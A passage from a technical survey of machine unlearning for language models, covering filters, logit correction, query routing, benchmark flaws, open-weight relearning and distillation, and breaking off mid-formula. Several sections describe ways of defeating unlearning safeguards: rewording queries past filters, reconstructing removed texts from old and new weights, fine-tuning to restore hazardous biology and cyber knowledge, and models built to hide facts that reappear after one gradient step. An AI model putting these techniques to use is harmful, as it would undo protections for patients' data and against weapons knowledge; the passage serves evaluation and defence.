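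Tests that compare models' answers can also miss differences on inputs close to the ones tested. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, changed forgotten CIFAR-10 images so slightly that a person would not notice. For more than 7% of the images, an unlearned network still recognised altered versions that a retrained one got wrong.

Hsu and colleagues go further and argue that such disagreement is inevitable even for certified models. Exact unlearning gives the unlearned and retrained networks the same distribution, but their argument treats the networks as identical. Two networks retrained with different seeds will also disagree about some altered images. The paper also states that altered images can break the (ε,δ) limits with probability 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)), but that expression is an upper bound, about three in 100,000 at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The 7% is evidence against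 a particular unlearning method only to the extent that it exceeds the disagreement between two retrained networks.

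## Language models behind a closed API

Retraining a large language model costs far more than retraining the image classifiers in the previous sections, and an operator that never publishes the weights may see little reason to do it. Suppose the hospital group fine-tunes a language model on patients' records and lets doctors query it through a closed API. When a patient withdraws, the group can leave the weights unchanged and control only which outputs reach the doctors.

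### Prompts and filters

The simplest controls work on text. An operator can add an instruction to every query, check each query before it reaches the model (an input filter), or check each draft answer before it reaches the customer (an output filter). Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tested all three in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*.

Researchers asked language models 300 questions about the Harry Potter books and told them to answer as if they had never known the series. For a 7-billion-weight Llama 2, this instruction halved a grader's score for how much familiarity with the books the answers showed, and larger models followed it better. But it also cut the small model's accuracy on HellaSwag, an unrelated test of common sense, from 57.7% to 18.9%.

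An instruction had no effect in tests on TOFU, a 2024 benchmark with 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on the full set and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are invented, no model can know them from elsewhere, and a model fine-tuned on only the remaining authors serves as the retrained model.

Output filters did much better. Thaker and colleagues sent each draft answer to a second model and asked whether it contained information about anyone on a list of names. With GPT-4 as the filter and 10 authors to remove, the service refused 97.5% of questions about those authors and correctly answered 99.6% of the others. With a small Llama 2 as the filter, it refused 99.5% but correctly answered only 9.9% of the others. Searching the text for the names worked about as well as GPT-4, mainly because nearly every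 TOFU question concerns one named author. Real records would be harder to filter, and a hospital that used an outside model as the filter would disclose patient data to it.

Output filters can't help when the answer is a single letter, as in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. An input filter cut accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 47.5%, while RMU, a fine-tuning method, cut it to 31.2%.

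Filters of this kind are still used as baselines. *ICCU* (2026) tests one whose prompt lists all the authors due for removal. A hospital group using such a filter would have to keep a list of everyone who had withdrawn and process it with every query.

### Correcting the model's scores

Two methods from 2024 instead adjust the logits before the service chooses each word. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents Unlearning from Logit Difference (ULD), which trains a small helper model to do the opposite of unlearning. The helper memorises the forget set and gives every possible word the same score for all other text. The service then multiplies the helper's logits by a strength α and subtracts them from the large model's logits.

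Suppose the large model completes "Isaac Newton was a famous ..." with logits of 6 for "physicist", 3 for "painter" and 2 for "sailor". These give probabilities of 94%, 5% and 2%. If the helper's logits are 5, 1 and 1 and α is 1, the corrected logits are 1, 2 and 1, and the probability of "physicist" drops to 21%. For a question about Aristotle, the helper's logits are all equal. Subtracting them lowers every logit by the same amount, which cancels when the service computes probabilities, as it did in linear filtration.

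The helper must use the same vocabulary as the large model. Ji and colleagues build it from the large model's first few layers and train about 20 million additional weights, which takes less than a third as long as the best competing method. However, the operator has to keep running the helper, a second model trained specifically to memorise the data that the operator was supposed to remove.

Subtraction can also overcorrect. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, the corrected model eventually generated the claim that Newton "never existed". A model retrained without one biography of Newton would not generate it.

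Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, use two small copies of one model. They freeze one copy and fine-tune the other, and add the difference between their logits to the large model's:

corrected logits = large model + α · (fine-tuned copy − frozen copy).

The difference starts at zero. Training changes the fine-tuned copy until the combined output meets the unlearning objective, and the large model's weights never change.

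Huang and colleagues state that the goal is to resemble a retrained model. They tuned each method until its answers about 10 removed TOFU authors overlapped in wording with the correct answers about as much as a retrained model's did. With one training objective, the average probability of the correct answer also matched the retrained model's, at 15.2%. On the 190 remaining authors, that probability was 26.1%, compared with 97.7% for the retrained model.

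### Sending some queries to another model

A company that builds on someone else's hosted model usually receives only text, so it can't correct the model's logits. Controlled Behavioral Divergence (CBD), published by Xie, Lin and colleagues in June 2026, is designed for this case. Its four-step procedure sends queries about the forget set to a small model that was never trained on that data.

1. The operator takes two copies of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. One copy, the reference model, stays frozen. The other, the probe, trains on the forget set while a penalty keeps its predictions close to the reference model's on the retain set.
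2. For each query, the system measures how much the two copies' predictions differ, using the KL divergence in both directions and averaging over the words. This gives a relevance score.
3. The operator chooses a threshold using sample questions from both sets.
4. If a query scores above the threshold, the reference model answers it. Otherwise, it goes to the large model.

The difficulty is that forgotten and retained questions often have the same form. One TOFU author's questions ask whether Adib Jarrah's works became films, and another's ask the same about Femi Oluwatoyin. A probe can easily react to the form instead of the name. CBD therefore limits how the forget set can change the probe's weights. For a small change v, let vᵀF_f v measure how far the predictions move on forgotten questions and vᵀF_r v how far they move on retained ones. The method keeps the directions in which the ratio

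vᵀF_f v / vᵀ(F_r + μI)v

is largest, where the small constant μ stops the denominator from reaching zero.

With 20 authors to remove, a randomly chosen forgotten question scored above a randomly chosen retained one 96% of the time. The figure was 48%, no better than chance, for an earlier version that only protected directions important to retained questions. At the chosen threshold, the system diverted 93% of forgotten questions and 3% of retained ones.

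Xie and colleagues compared the answers with those of a retrained model and retested the two logit methods. In the table, overlap is the share of the correct answer's wording that a model reproduces in order, and utility combines scores on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts.

| Model, 20 authors removed | Overlap, forgotten | Probability of correct answer, forgotten | Utility |
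|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.9% | 78.4% | 75.4 |
| Retrained | 39.9% | 32.8% | 73.1 |
| ULD | 18.7% | 75.9% | 62.5 |
| Offset unlearning | 27.0% | 75.3% | 35.2 |
| CBD | 38.2% | 28.7% | 74.9 |

CBD comes closest to the retrained model in every column. But these scores are averages, and any forgotten question that the system fails to divert goes to the original model, which can still answer it. At a 93% detection rate, that would be about 28 of the 400 questions.

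The results for offset unlearning need some caution, because Xie and colleagues print its formula with the sign of the difference reversed. The reversal would not matter if they trained the small model through the combined output, as Huang and colleagues did. Otherwise, it would push the model's answers towards the data it was meant to forget.

On WMDP, CBD lowered accuracy from 51.0% to 25.7%, which is close to chance for questions with four options. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 59.0% to 52.7%. ULD and offset unlearning barely changed the WMDP score. WMDP has no retrained model to compare against, so these results only show that CBD withholds answers.

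### Matching a retrained model or refusing to answer

Of these methods, only offset unlearning explicitly aims to resemble a retrained model. Ji and colleagues require the model to lose the knowledge unique to the forget set, but their method gives no reason to expect it to behave like a retrained one. Filters only withhold answers. Xie and colleagues report a retrained model's scores but describe their aim as reducing exposure to the data, not erasing it. The original model also stays in service, much as it does in Baumhauer and colleagues' package of two models.

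Yoon and colleagues classify input filters, output filters and logit subtraction as external filters that remove nothing the model has learned. That is correct about the weights, but a system with its original weights could still meet the output-level standard.

Refusals usually fail this standard because a retrained model rarely refuses. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) asked a model that had not been trained on any text about the invented geologist Hina Ameen what genre she wrote in, and it answered horror. If a model says it can't discuss Hina Ameen but invents a genre for any other unfamiliar name, it reveals that her name was singled out. In the hospital's case, a doctor could learn from the refusal that a patient had been in the training data and withdrawn.

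CBD avoids refusals by having another model answer. An observer might still notice that the service becomes much less capable whenever a query mentions a certain person.

There is still a good argument for refusing. Thaker and colleagues found that fine-tuned models were more likely to make up answers about removed topics, which can be dangerous when people rely on the answers, as a doctor might for a diagnosis. The operator may therefore have to choose between refusing, which is safer, and answering in a way that hides the removal.

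### TOFU's truth ratio and MUSE's membership test

TOFU tests resemblance to a retrained model with a number for each forgotten question, the truth ratio:

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of the correct answer, reworded.

Each probability is adjusted for the answer's length. If the wrong answers' average probability is 0.2 and the correct answer's is 0.5, the ratio of wrong to correct is 0.4. A model with no information about the author should assign right and wrong answers about the same probability, giving a ratio near 1.

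The benchmark then uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of a retrained one. For every value, the test computes the share of questions in each model whose ratio lies below it, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. The test's p-value is the "forget quality". A value near 1 means that the test found no difference.

Passing the test does not show that an unlearned model's outputs match a retrained model's. At the usual 5% threshold, the test detects only gaps larger than about 0.30 with 40 questions, as in TOFU's smallest forget set, and about 0.10 with 400. Suppose a filter lets the original model answer 28 of 400 questions and matches the retrained model on the rest. The gap is at most 0.07, so the filtered model will usually pass.

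The test also pools all the questions, so it can't detect a model that has the right set of ratios attached to the wrong questions. Baumhauer and colleagues' definition of weak unlearning has the same gap. The test measures the probabilities of fixed answers, not the text the model writes. McKinney and colleagues' method scored 0.87 with 10 authors removed, but when they asked the unlearned model about Hina Ameen's genre, it repeatedly produced fragments of her name.

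The test doesn't suit filters. If a filter blocks any text containing an author's name, the correct answer often has probability zero and the truth ratio is undefined. Thaker and colleagues accept that their filters would fail, but argue that an API customer never has a retrained model to compare with. This is a fair objection to running a statistical test between two models, but it doesn't address the refusals, which a customer can recognise by asking about an invented name.

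MUSE, also from 2024, scores unlearning in six ways. One is a membership inference attack on the forgotten texts, which compares the attack's AUC on the unlearned model with its AUC on a retrained one. If the AUC is 0.5 on the retrained model, an AUC of 0.7 after unlearning suggests that traces of the texts remain, while an AUC of 0.2 reveals that they were removed, as unusually low scores did in the guessing game.

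Two of MUSE's other measures, for memorised passages and memorised facts, do not compare the model with a retrained one. They count lower overlap with the original text as better, so a model that refuses every question gets the best possible score, even though a retrained model would get some words right.

The same problem affects how researchers use TOFU. Yoon and colleagues found that several later papers leave out the retrained model and count any failure to give the correct answer as success. Even Xie and colleagues, who include a retrained model, rank methods by dividing utility by how much of the forgotten answers remains. By that measure, with two authors removed, ULD scored 4.39 and the retrained model 1.98. If the goal is to match the retrained model, a score more than twice as high is a sign of suppression. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026),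 a survey of work up to mid-2026, concludes that TOFU, MUSE and similar benchmarks measure suppression well but can't certify removal.

### Probabilities and repeated queries

Some APIs return log-probabilities with each word, and a test of the text alone doesn't cover them. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues trained models to answer questions about removed authors with phrases such as "I don't have that information". These replies overlapped with the correct answers no more than a retrained model's did, but the models still gave the correct answers an average probability of 91.5%. A customer who could score candidate answers would therefore find almost everything still there, even though the text alone would reveal little of it.

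Hiding the probabilities makes this harder but not impossible, because customers can ask the same question many times. If the service samples its answers at random, 1,000 repetitions are enough to estimate a probability near 50% to within about three percentage points. An answer with a probability of 0.1% would have a 63% chance of appearing at least once.

Repeated attempts also help a customer get past filters. Thaker and colleagues assume a curious customer who asks ordinary questions and never adapts them to earlier answers. A more determined customer can reword a question until it gets through. If a filter misses 7% of questions about a patient, and each rewording independently has that chance of getting through, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 52% of the time. Rewordings aren't independent in practice, but an attacker can try more than ten and choose them deliberately. With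 enough queries, a customer may recover some of the weights, although for large language models this has so far been limited to the final layer.

### The model before and after removal

*TRACE* (2026) shows that someone with both the original and the unlearned model can reconstruct the removed texts without knowing anything about them in advance.

It first compares the two models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word or word fragment. Unlearning usually changes only the embeddings of fragments that occur in the texts it processes, so the changed ones give the attacker a short vocabulary. The attack then builds sentences from this vocabulary one fragment at a time and keeps the candidates with the highest score

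(P_after − P_before) / P_before^A,

where P is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, and A grows slowly with the length of the text. Take A = 2. A removed sentence whose perplexity rose from 2 to 20 scores 4.5. An ordinary sentence that went from 2 to 2.2 scores 0.05, and a string of nonsense that went from 500 to 900 scores 0.0016.

In one test on MUSE with TinyLlama, this search recovered 76% of the removed texts in full, compared with 17.5% when it ranked candidates by the original model alone. The unlearned model therefore leaked information about the texts that was hard to extract from the original model alone.

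The attack also works without weights if the service returns the probability of each word, but it then has to search the whole vocabulary. In the same test, this version recovered 55% of the texts when the models had trained on them for five epochs and 27.5% when they had trained for four, so data that a model saw just once in a huge training set would probably be much harder to recover.

A customer running this search would need the old and new versions of the model online at once, because each step depends on the answers to the one before. Services that keep old versions available after an update make this possible. An operator that removes data can prevent the search by withdrawing the old version immediately. Customers can still use answers they saved, and even exact retraining left a small fraction of the texts recoverable, which neither standard requires an operator to prevent.

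### A fine-tuning endpoint

Some services let customers fine-tune a private version of the model on their own data. The operator keeps the weights, but the customer chooses a computation on them and sees the resulting model's answers. Testing the unlearned model's answers isn't enough here, because the operator would also have to know how it answers after every kind of fine-tuning that customers might request. The weight-level standard covers all of these through the post-processing rule. Filters and CBD leave the unwanted knowledge in the model that customers fine-tune, so they depend entirely on the filter still detecting that knowledge in whatever the new version writes.

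McKinney and colleagues studied this case with a method called K-FADE, which does change the weights. It is related to the Newton step in certified removal. Let G measure how much a small change in the weights alters the model's predictions on the retain set. Each step moves the weights by an amount proportional to

(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L,

where ∇L is the direction that most increases the loss on the forget set and λ keeps the inverse stable. Dividing by G makes the steps small in directions that would disturb retained answers. For a large model, G is too big to store, so the method approximates it with much smaller matrices for each layer.

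On Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, K-FADE cut accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.3% to 30.1%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%. Fine-tuning the unlearned model for 200 steps restored nearly all of the biology score. RMU and ELM, the two methods compared with K-FADE, lost their effect even after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text. K-FADE resisted that better, but it did not resist fine-tuning on biology papers.

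The operator can respond by applying the removal again, without repeating the work. It saves the change that unlearning made to the original weights and adds this to the customer's version:

new weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights).

Adding the saved change lowered the biology scores again, even for a model that the researchers had fine-tuned directly on part of the forget set. K-FADE's saved change worked much better than RMU's or ELM's. An operator could add the change automatically after every fine-tuning job, with almost no extra computation.

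The evidence supports a claim of suppression. WMDP has no retrained model, so nobody can say whether the repaired model behaves like one that never learned the material and then received the same fine-tuning. The comparison centres on the hazardous questions, but an operator would also want to know how much the added change harms the customer's fine-tuning task. McKinney and colleagues say that K-FADE gives no formal guarantee and isn't meant for handling requests from people who withdraw their data. The method also works only while the operator controls the weights, since people who downloaded them would have no reason to add the change back.

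### Stolen weights, staff and auditors

All the methods in this section rely in some form on an assumption that Xie and colleagues state, that every query has to pass through the protective layer. A thief who copies the large model's file gets the original model, with nothing removed. If the thief also takes ULD's helper or CBD's probe, they get a small model trained on exactly the records the operator wanted to remove, which may be the easiest place to look for them.

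Staff can reach the unfiltered model without stealing anything. Engineers test models without the filters, and other internal programs may call the model directly. In a hospital group, staff are often the people from whom a patient most wants to keep a record. A filter on the public service doesn't stop them unless the group also applies it to every internal use.

An auditor with customer access can check only whether the service withholds the answers, and may mistake a good filter for removal. To judge the weights, the auditor needs both the weights file and the procedure that produced it. Operators often keep the original model too, for audits and to undo faulty updates. *TRACE* identifies these stored copies as the source of the leak. Operators that keep them need to protect them at least as carefully as the records themselves, but deleting them removes the easiest way to show an auditor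 what changed.

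## Language models released with open weights

Like the thief in the previous section, anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets it without the operator's filters, helper models or routing. The operator also can't recall the model. Any unlearning therefore has to be done in the weights before publication.

A model may answer every question as a model retrained without the removed material would, and still regain that material after very little fine-tuning. Questioning the finished model is therefore not enough to check a removal, though it is the easiest way.

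### Same answers, different weights

Take a model with two weights, a and b, that answers a query x with a·b·x. With (a, b) = (1, 2) it computes 2x. With (0.1, 20) it also computes 2x, so no query can tell the two versions apart. Suppose that (1, 2) is the retrained model, (0.1, 20) is the unlearned one, and the operator wanted to remove the answer 3 at x = 1. Someone now fine-tunes both towards that answer, using half the squared error as the loss:

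½(a·b − 3)².

The slope of this loss is (ab − 3)·b in the direction of a, and (ab − 3)·a in the direction of b. Since ab − 3 is −1 for both models, a gradient step of size 0.001 adds 0.001·b to a and 0.001·a to b. The new answers are

(1 + 0.002) · (2 + 0.001) = 2.005 and
(0.1 + 0.02) · (20 + 0.0001) = 2.400.

| Weights | Answer before | After one step | Steps needed to pass 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
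| (1, 2) | 2 | 2.005 | about 380 |
| (0.1, 20) | 2 | 2.400 | 5 |

The first step changes the answer by about 0.001·(a² + b²). Queries reveal only the product ab, but how fast each model learns also depends on a² + b², which is 5 for one model and about 400 for the other.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that even unlimited queries can't certify how a model will behave after fine-tuning. Inserting a matrix and its inverse between two layers of a network leaves every answer the same but changes the gradients. Under mild conditions, for any forbidden answer and any fine-tuning data, even data unrelated to that answer, some choice of matrix makes the network give the forbidden answer after a single gradient step. A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden answers a network can hide in this way can grow in proportion to its number of hidden parameters.

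These theorems show that such models exist, not that unlearning tends to produce them. Bakman and colleagues deliberately trained two language models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, to conceal facts about TOFU's invented authors, to show that the effect is possible in real language models. Both models scored 0 for revealing the facts, then 1, the maximum, after one gradient step on 32 ordinary instruction-following examples. The same step left the unmodified 3-billion-weight model at 0 and moved the unmodified 7-billion-weight model from 0.125 to 0.150.

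The results depended on the choice of data. After a step on a different collection of instructions, the smaller model still scored 1 but the larger one only 0.175, and a step on mathematics problems revealed nothing in either. The concealing models also did not answer exactly as ordinary ones did, so thorough questioning might have exposed them. Bakman and colleagues do not claim that standard training produces such fragile models, and they leave open how common milder fragility is.

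The weight-level standard does not have this gap, since by the post-processing rule models with indistinguishable weights remain so after the same fine-tuning.

### The relearning test

A relearning test fine-tunes an unlearned model and measures how fast the removed knowledge returns. The speed means little by itself, because fine-tuning on the removed material would teach it to any model. The test therefore needs a second run that fine-tunes a retrained model on the same data, with the same number of steps and the same settings. In the example, 2.400 is a bad sign only because the retrained model reached 2.005. Golatkar and colleagues made this comparison for image classifiers in 2020, measuring relearning time against a retrained network.

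The importance of the second run depends on the fine-tuning data. If the data contain the removed facts, both models will learn them and only the difference in speed is informative. Researchers can also split the forget set, fine-tune on one part and test on the other. A retrained model should then learn few of the tested facts, though it may pick up the question format or some general knowledge of the subject. If the data are harmless and unrelated to the removed facts, a retrained model should recover nothing, so any recovery by the unlearned model suggests that its weights still hold some of the removed information.

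In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (February 2026), Yoon, Hong and colleagues studied fine-tuning on harmless data. They define successful unlearning by comparison with a model retrained without the forget set, and state that fine-tuning that retrained model on harmless data should not bring the removed content back. Their main experiments don't include a retrained model, but their scoring makes this less of a problem. They took a Llama 2 model that had learned about TOFU's invented authors, removed 10 of them, and asked for an author's full name given a birthplace and date of birth. An answer counted only if it contained the exact name, and a retrained model would almost never guess "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" from a date and a city.

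They compared two sets of fine-tuning data. The first contained other questions about the removed authors, such as where they were born. The second asked for the full names of authors who had not been removed, in the same form as the test questions. With all three unlearning methods, the second set brought back more of the removed names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, the second set restored names within a few updates. The first set restored none, even though its text contained the names.

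Yoon, Hong and colleagues traced this to the form of the answers. Each answer is a stock sentence followed by a name, and unlearning suppressed the stock sentence more than the name. Fine-tuning on other authors' names restored the sentence, and the removed names came back with it, so they had still been in the weights.

Unlearning on many rewordings of the forget-set questions removed this weakness, and no names returned after 50 steps. The model also retained more about the remaining authors. Its answers about them overlapped 41% with the correct ones, compared with 10% without rewording, but 41% is still a heavy loss.

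Yoon, Hong and colleagues also question a finding from an earlier benchmark, BLUR, that text on the removed topic restores the most knowledge. BLUR's on-topic datasets were larger, so models trained on them for more steps. When they gave every dataset the same number of training steps, most of the advantage disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, even meaningless filler text restored about as much knowledge as text about the books. Someone who downloads an unlearned model and adapts it to an unrelated task could therefore undo the removal without meaning to.

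### Relearning hazardous knowledge

The usual test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP, where random guessing scores 25%. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, September 2026) applied 12 unlearning methods to the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 and gave 11 of the resulting models the same small amount of fine-tuning on text from the forget set. The table shows four of these 11 models. Adaptive-RMU is a variant of RMU, and NPO trains the model to treat the forget set as examples of undesirable answers. The original model scored 69.8% on biology, 44.2% on cyberattacks and 65.7% on general knowledge.

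| Method | Biology, unlearned | Biology, fine-tuned | Cyber, unlearned | Cyber, fine-tuned | General knowledge, unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 25.9% | 44.1% | 64.7% |
| Adaptive-RMU | 26.9% | 68.7% | 25.6% | 44.2% | 61.4% |
| NPO | 52.9% | 69.4% | 27.6% | 42.9% | 62.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.6% | 26.6% | 26.8% |

Averaged over the two subjects, accuracy rose by 0.27 for RMU and 0.30 for Adaptive-RMU, returning both models almost exactly to their accuracy before unlearning. The model unlearned with gradient ascent did not recover at all, but its general knowledge had also fallen almost to chance, so its failure to relearn is not evidence that the targeted knowledge was removed.

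There was no retrained model to compare with, so the models may have learned some of the answers from the fine-tuning text. They seem not to have learned many, because the text was a small part of the forget set and the two tests contain 3,260 questions. Three other methods left the model practically unchanged, and the same fine-tuning raised those models' scores by less than one percentage point, which also suggests that the text added little to what the original model already knew.

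Ataee and Triantafillou also measured how much each method changed the model's sensitivity to its weights on the forget set. Larger changes were associated with more recovery (rank correlation 0.65 across the 11 models), partly because methods that changed almost nothing had nothing to recover. Still, a large internal change is not a sign of lasting removal. The results also depend on the model. On the 32-billion-weight Qwen3, RMU left biology accuracy at 83%, so the relearning test had nothing to detect.

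Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, published in May, offer an explanation for such quick recovery and a method designed to prevent it. The numbers that a language model computes internally for each piece of text vary mostly along a few dominant directions, which many texts share. Unlearning mainly changes the model along these directions, and fine-tuning often reverses more than 90% of the change there. In their simplified analysis, T steps of fine-tuning reverse a share of roughly

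1 − e^(−c·σ²·T)

of the change along a direction with variance σ², where c is a constant. If fine-tuning reverses 90% of the change along a dominant direction, the same number of steps reverses only about 2.3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Xiao and colleagues' method, minor component unlearning, removes the dominant directions from the unlearning loss so that training changes the weaker ones. By the formula alone, this only delays the reversal, because fine-tuning would undo 90% of the change in the weaker direction after a hundred times as many steps as in the stronger one. They also argue that gradients along the weak directions largely cancel out across different texts, so even long fine-tuning could not restore what was removed. Their experiments used too little fine-tuning to settle this.

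Researchers tested the method on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. They unlearned the whole forget set, fine-tuned the model on 80% of it and measured accuracy on the other 20%. They chose the two parts to share as little information as possible. The original model scored 57.6% on cyberattack questions and 64.0% on biology questions. The base method pushes the output of certain layers away from its original direction. Gradient filtering, an earlier technique, removes dominant directions from each weight update.

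| Method | Cyber, unlearned | Cyber, fine-tuned | Biology, unlearned | Biology, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base method | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| With minor components | 26.0% | 52.0% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| With gradient filtering | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| With both | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

Combining gradient filtering with minor component unlearning leaves general knowledge nearly intact, with scores of 64.7% after cyber unlearning and 64.5% after biology unlearning, compared with 65.1% originally. Most of the resistance to relearning comes from gradient filtering. Minor component unlearning lowers the relearned cyber score by 3.8 points when added to the base method and by 5.6 points when added to gradient filtering.

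Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between the scores before and after fine-tuning, which narrows from 17.0 to 5.7 points on cyber when they add their method to gradient filtering. Half of that improvement comes from a higher score before fine-tuning, 25.9% instead of 20.2%, because the model had forgotten less. The score after fine-tuning is the better measure for an open-weight release, since it shows how capable a downloader could make the model. Without a retrained model for comparison, it is also unclear whether the remaining 5.7 points are recovered knowledge or ordinary learning.

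Xiao and colleagues tested only relearning, so they warn against treating unlearning as a complete safety guarantee. Users of open-weight models often quantize them, rounding the weights to fewer digits to save memory. Ataee and Triantafillou cite evidence that quantization alone can restore supposedly unlearned knowledge.

### Filtering the data before training

Unlike the hospital group, a developer who wants to remove knowledge about biological weapons usually doesn't know exactly which records to remove. McKinney and colleagues note that developers often can't tell which training texts gave a model a particular ability. The forget set is then a collection of examples of the unwanted knowledge, and the model may never have trained on those examples. Without a list of texts to remove, there is no retain set, and so no retrained model to use as the comparison for the weight-level standard.

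In their survey, Shankar and colleagues classify hazardous knowledge as a threat that only equivalence to a retrained model can address, and they find that none of the methods they review reliably achieves this. But the requirement is incomplete until someone decides which texts to exclude from the retrained model's training data. A biology textbook may help with both medicine and weapons, so reasonable developers could disagree about whether to exclude it.

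To filter the data before training, the developer must decide which texts to exclude, write a rule for excluding them, apply it to the whole training collection and train the model on the rest. The resulting model meets the weight-level standard for the excluded texts because it was trained without them. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues argue that filtering the initial training data of open-weight language models builds in safeguards that resist tampering. A filtered model has no suppressed version of the excluded knowledge for fine-tuning to uncover.

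To filter the training data, the developer has to classify an enormous amount of text before training and can't change the decision afterwards without starting again. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, considered precise filtering at this scale impractical.

Even a filter that caught every text about cyberattacks might not keep a model from learning to carry them out, because a model that gets better at programming may also get better at finding and exploiting faults in programs. The standard limits the influence of particular texts, but a model can gain an ability from texts that nobody thought to exclude.

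### Distilling into fresh weights

If a model has already trained on the unwanted material, the developer can use distillation to replace it with a new model and discard the old weights. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues tested whether this removes the information that unlearning leaves in the weights, using models small enough to retrain.

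They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens (words or word fragments) of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean as the knowledge to remove. A second model, trained only on the English text, served as the retrained model. They then trained two students, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights, to reproduce the retrained model's probabilities on both languages. Both students matched the retrained model's outputs almost perfectly.

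All three models then received the same fine-tuning on Korean text. The student that started from the bilingual weights learned Korean much faster than the retrained model, while the student that started from random weights learned it at about the same speed as the retrained model. A second experiment, which removed multiplication and division and kept addition and subtraction, had the same outcome. The two students had the same teacher and gave nearly the same answers, so the difference in speed must come from what the old weights still contained. This is stronger evidence than the WMDP results because the comparison includes a real retrained model.

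In practice no retrained model is available as a teacher, so Lee and colleagues next used unlearned models. They applied one of three standard unlearning methods and distilled the result into a randomly initialized student. The students relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Unlearning needed labelled examples amounting to less than 0.01% of the training text, and distillation needed no labels, whereas filtering requires labels for all of the text.

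The student's resistance to relearning depends on the quality of the teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on the operations it was meant to keep and 6.8% on those it was meant to lose. Another method, which trains the model to spread its probabilities evenly over all possible answers on the forget set, achieved 80% and 1.3%. The student distilled from the RMU model was less resistant to relearning than the student distilled from the other model, but more resistant than the RMU model itself.

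The post-processing rule may explain why fresh weights help. A student that starts from random weights is computed entirely from the distillation texts and the teacher's answers to them. If those answers are (ε,δ)-indistinguishable from a retrained model's, the student's weights are (ε,δ)-indistinguishable from those of a student taught by the retrained model. Distillation can thus turn an output-level guarantee into a weight-level one, with a distilled retrained model as the reference. The guarantee must cover the teacher's full probabilities on all the distillation texts taken together. Both students must also use the same texts, which must exclude the forget set, so the hospital group could not include the withdrawn patient's record. Lee and colleagues have no such guarantee for their teachers, and their distillation texts included Korean, so their evidence is experimental.

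Distilling into random weights costs about as much as training a new model. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned weights only partly before distillation. The student starts from

(1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · β · random noise,

where α sets how much of the old weights to discard and β sets the size of the noise. At α = 0 nothing changes, and with both set to 1 the student starts from scratch. Higher values of α made the students more resistant to relearning but required more training to restore their other abilities. At its strongest, the method matched the resistance of a model trained on filtered data with 60–80% of the computation. At any α below 1, part of the old weights remains in the starting point, so the argument from the post-processing rule no longer applies.

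The results on WMDP were weaker. With Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion weights, α was 0.25 and β was 0, so before distillation the method only shrank the weights, by a quarter. The students relearned hazardous knowledge more slowly, but their general knowledge scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little training, since they distilled on text amounting to only 0.015% of Gemma's original training data. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it at full scale.

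### What a perfect match leaves possible

Even if an unlearned model matched a retrained one perfectly, someone who downloaded it could still teach it the removed material. In the example with two weights, the (1, 2) model reaches 2.9 after about 380 steps even though it never contained any information about the answer 3. The weight-level standard guarantees only that the removed data give the downloader no head start.

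The value of that guarantee depends on what the operator removed. It protects the hospital group's patient almost completely, because a downloader would already need the patient's record to teach it to the model, so fine-tuning discloses nothing new. It protects less against misuse of instructions for a cyberattack, because the harm comes from a capable model that has the knowledge, wherever it learned it. A downloader who can find the instructions elsewhere can fine-tune the model on them, or include them in a prompt, and use the model's general ability to apply them. Filtering or exact unlearning makes this harder, but only slightly if the missing material is easy to find.

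### No faster to relearn than a retrained model

These results suggest a standard between the output-level and weight-level ones. An unlearned model would pass if fine-tuning restored the removed knowledge no faster than it would teach that knowledge to a retrained model. Two published measures come close to this standard.

Bakman and colleagues define a model as robust to a dataset if, after one gradient step of any size on that dataset, it still gives none of the answers on a forbidden list. This definition is precise, but it does not refer to a retrained model, and a retrained model can fail it. Suppose the forbidden answer is 3 at x = 1 and the dataset contains only that answer. A step of size 0.186 makes the (1, 2) model output exactly 3 at x = 1. The definition is reasonable for harmless data, but for data that contain the removed material it demands more than retraining can achieve.

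Lee and colleagues use a score that does include the comparison. Let P be a model's performance on the removed task after relearning. Their score is

(P_method − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned),

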